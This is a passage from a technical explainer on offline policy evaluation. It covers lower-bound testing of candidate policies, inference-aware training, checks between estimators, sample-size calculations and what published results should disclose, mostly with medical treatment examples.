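U is also hard to calculate for neural networks. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that only a trivial bound was available for them, so many methods penalise distance from the recorded actions instead. The KL penalty used on language models is similar. Such penalties don't shrink as records accumulate, so training may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data. In tests on four simple video games, pessimistic training usually did well with both expert and exploratory data. In Freeway, however, it barely improved on imitating the recorded actions, while ordinary training came close to the best possible result when the data contained an intermediate amount of exploration.

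With α = 1, researchers can report V̂(π*) − U(π*) as a lower bound, because U holds for every policy, including the one that training chose. The estimate V̂(π*) is still not a fair score. Li and colleagues, working on offline reinforcement learning, point out that with limited data, only a pessimistic estimator can reduce the upward bias of the highest estimate. They construct the least conservative such estimator whose chance of overestimating falls at a chosen rate as the number of records grows, although computing it exactly is impractical for large problems. A limit based on sampling error doesn't account for unrecorded causes, so the lower bound can be too high when they are present.

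### Proposing one policy and testing it

Thomas and colleagues combine training on a lower bound with a separate test:

1. Put one fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Using the training set alone, predict which policies would pass the later test, and choose the one with the highest WIS estimate. If none seems likely to pass, choose the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
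3. Calculate a lower bound on this one candidate's value from the test set.
4. Adopt the policy if the bound reaches a required value, such as the old policy's. Otherwise adopt nothing.

The researchers choose the permitted error rate, for example 5 percent. The simplest lower bound, from a t-test, is the average of the weighted rewards minus t · s/√m, where s is their standard deviation, m is the number of test records and t depends on the error rate. This treats the average as normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation when a few importance weights are very large. A stricter bound avoids this assumption but needs more data.

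Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated control problem. With the strict bound, it found an improvement after 900 recorded runs, and with 5,000 runs every version reached the best policy. When they repeated the procedure and collected new data after each round, they could confirm an improvement after as few as 50 runs using a *bootstrap* bound, which estimates the error by resampling the records. Wrong acceptances stayed below 0.6 percent on Mountain Car, and there were none in a grid world or an advertising problem based on company data.

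Repeating the test raises the chance of accepting at least one bad policy. Over k rounds, that chance can be up to k times the error rate of a single round, so ten rounds at 5 percent allow a chance of up to 50 percent. The 2015 paper gave too low a limit, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommended in practice also reuses old test records in later rounds. Those records have already influenced which policies researchers try next, so the later tests are not fully independent. Thomas and colleagues accepted this because they expected the bias to be small and the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh it.

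Other researchers have tried to make the test less wasteful. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several candidates at once and controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted policies that are bad, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the chance of accepting any bad policy. Jiang and Li replaced importance sampling with DR on Mountain Car and got much larger improvements, because the test could rarely accept a policy far from the old one when it used importance sampling. DR can also learn its value function from the training set, which leaves the whole test set for scoring.

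In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the trained policy may make no choice for some patients, who then receive whatever the old policy would give them. The test puts a lower bound on the gain over the old policy, and those patients add nothing to that gain.

### Training with the test in view

A policy may be a real improvement and still fail a significance test if its importance weights make the estimate too noisy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) therefore proposes training for both a large gain and a large expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error on the test data. Training uses the test patients' recorded characteristics but not their treatments or outcomes, so the policy can't fit chance errors in the test outcomes.

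Suppose a test set contains 800 patients who received treatment A or B by coin toss. A improves everyone's outcome by 0.2 on average. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the patients and 2 for the others. If we measure outcomes from the midpoint between the two treatments, the formulas of Bastani and colleagues give these results:

| Policy | Gain over the coin toss | Expected z-score | Chance of exceeding 1.96 |
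|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 0.100 | 1.9 | 49% |
| A for all the steadier patients and 53% of the others | 0.053 | 4.1 | 98% |

The second policy gives up almost half the gain and is nearly certain to pass. It assigns treatments to the variable patients with nearly the same probabilities as the coin toss, which keeps most of their noise out of the estimated gain. Policies in between give up less of the gain but are less likely to pass, and the researchers choose among them. But if A is better for everyone, the second policy withholds it from many patients only to make the test easier to pass.

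The calculation assumes that the researchers know the average outcomes and their spread, but in practice they have to predict both from the training data. Bastani and colleagues report simulations in which their method found policies with improvements they could be confident in, while ordinary training did not. They also assume that the data record every common cause of treatment and outcome. If one is missing, training for a high z-score can select a policy whose estimate is precise but wrong.

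### Checking for a shared bias

Scoring the policy with a second estimator helps when its assumptions differ from those of the estimator used for training. When Li replaced the true logging probabilities with estimated ones, importance sampling was off by more than 10 percent in 37 to 63 percent of tests, up from 6.3 percent, while the typical error of the doubly robust (DR) estimator hardly changed. On one simulated dataset with a poor outcome model, using that model alone became less accurate than importance sampling, while DR lost much less accuracy. A large disagreement between estimators can therefore reveal a faulty model.

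Agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose two estimates have a shared error c and separate errors d₁ and d₂. Their difference is

V̂₁ − V̂₂ = (c + d₁) − (c + d₂) = d₁ − d₂

so comparing them gives no information about c. In the earlier example of an ineffective treatment, c was 12 percentage points for both importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation, because neither included the severity that only the doctors could see.

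An estimate and its reference value can also agree because they share chance errors. Li judged several estimators against reference values from three randomised trials. In every trial, an estimator that used importance weights looked best when the reference came from the same people as the estimates, but the outcome model alone looked best when the reference came from other people. The reference was itself a weighted average, so sampling noise it shared with the weighted estimators probably explains the difference.

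Data from another source help if the treatments there were not chosen for the same hidden reasons. Records from an earlier randomised trial meet this condition because chance alone decided which treatment each patient got, with probabilities the researchers know. The trial must have included the treatments the policy would choose and the kinds of patients it would treat. For a language model trained on an AI judge's grades, ratings from people are a more independent check than a second AI judge.

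The most direct check is a randomised trial of the policy. Researchers randomly assign patients to treatment guided by the policy or to usual care, then compare the average outcomes. Severity can't influence the assignment, and the comparison needs neither importance weights nor a value function. The result can still be wrong because of sampling error or a fault in the chosen outcome measure. If researchers try several policies and report only the best, the optimizer's curse again inflates its score. The result also may not hold outside the hospitals in the trial, just as an attempt to repeat San Jose's job training elsewhere failed.

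### How many patients a test needs

If about 80 percent of patients survive, the survival reward has a standard deviation of 0.4. A new policy appears to raise survival by 0.02, or two patients in a hundred. If outcomes vary about as much among heavily weighted patients as among the rest, the standard error is roughly 0.4/√ESS. To tell the gain from zero at 95 percent confidence, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors:

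ESS ≥ (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,540

At an ESS of 10 percent of the records, this takes about 15,400 test patients. The calculation treats the old policy's value as known, but estimating it from the same patients would change the answer by only about a tenth. The overlap between the policies matters far more:

| Source of the test data | ESS as a share of patients | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
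| Patients treated under the new policy | 100% | 1,540 |
| Earlier trial that assigned two treatments by coin toss, for a policy that always picks one of them | 50% | 3,080 |
| Hospital records with fairly good overlap | 10% | 15,400 |
| Hospital records with the overlap in Rhee's stroke study | 0.21% | About 730,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic for planning a study, because if the true gain is exactly 0.02, half of all estimates will fall below the threshold. An 80 percent chance of detecting the gain requires an ESS of about 3,140, or 31,400 patients if the ESS is 10 percent of the sample.

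A new trial with a control group of equal size would need about 6,150 patients to meet the original threshold, since both averages have sampling error. That is fewer than the 15,400 hospital records, although the records already exist and the trial would have to recruit its patients.

### What a published result should disclose

Readers can't work out from a score alone how independent it was of training. A published result should therefore state:

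- Which records the researchers used to train the policy, choose its settings and calculate the final score, and how often they looked at the test results before settling on a policy.
- How many policies and settings they tried, including those they abandoned.
- Whether the score belongs to the policy they propose to use or is an average over policies retrained on different folds.
- Which models, reward definitions or judges they used for both training and scoring.
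- The estimated gain over the old policy with its interval, and scores from the same method for simple alternatives, such as choosing at random or never treating.
- The ESS, the mean weight and the largest weight, along with how they obtained the logging probabilities. A poor model of those probabilities can make the ESS misleading. When Li assumed that everyone had the same chance of treatment, importance sampling had a typical error of 3.7 percent in the quarter of tests with the lowest ESS and 34.9 percent in the quarter with the highest.
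- Which unrecorded causes could affect both treatment and outcome, how strong they would have to be to erase the gain, and whether any of the evidence comes from randomised treatment.
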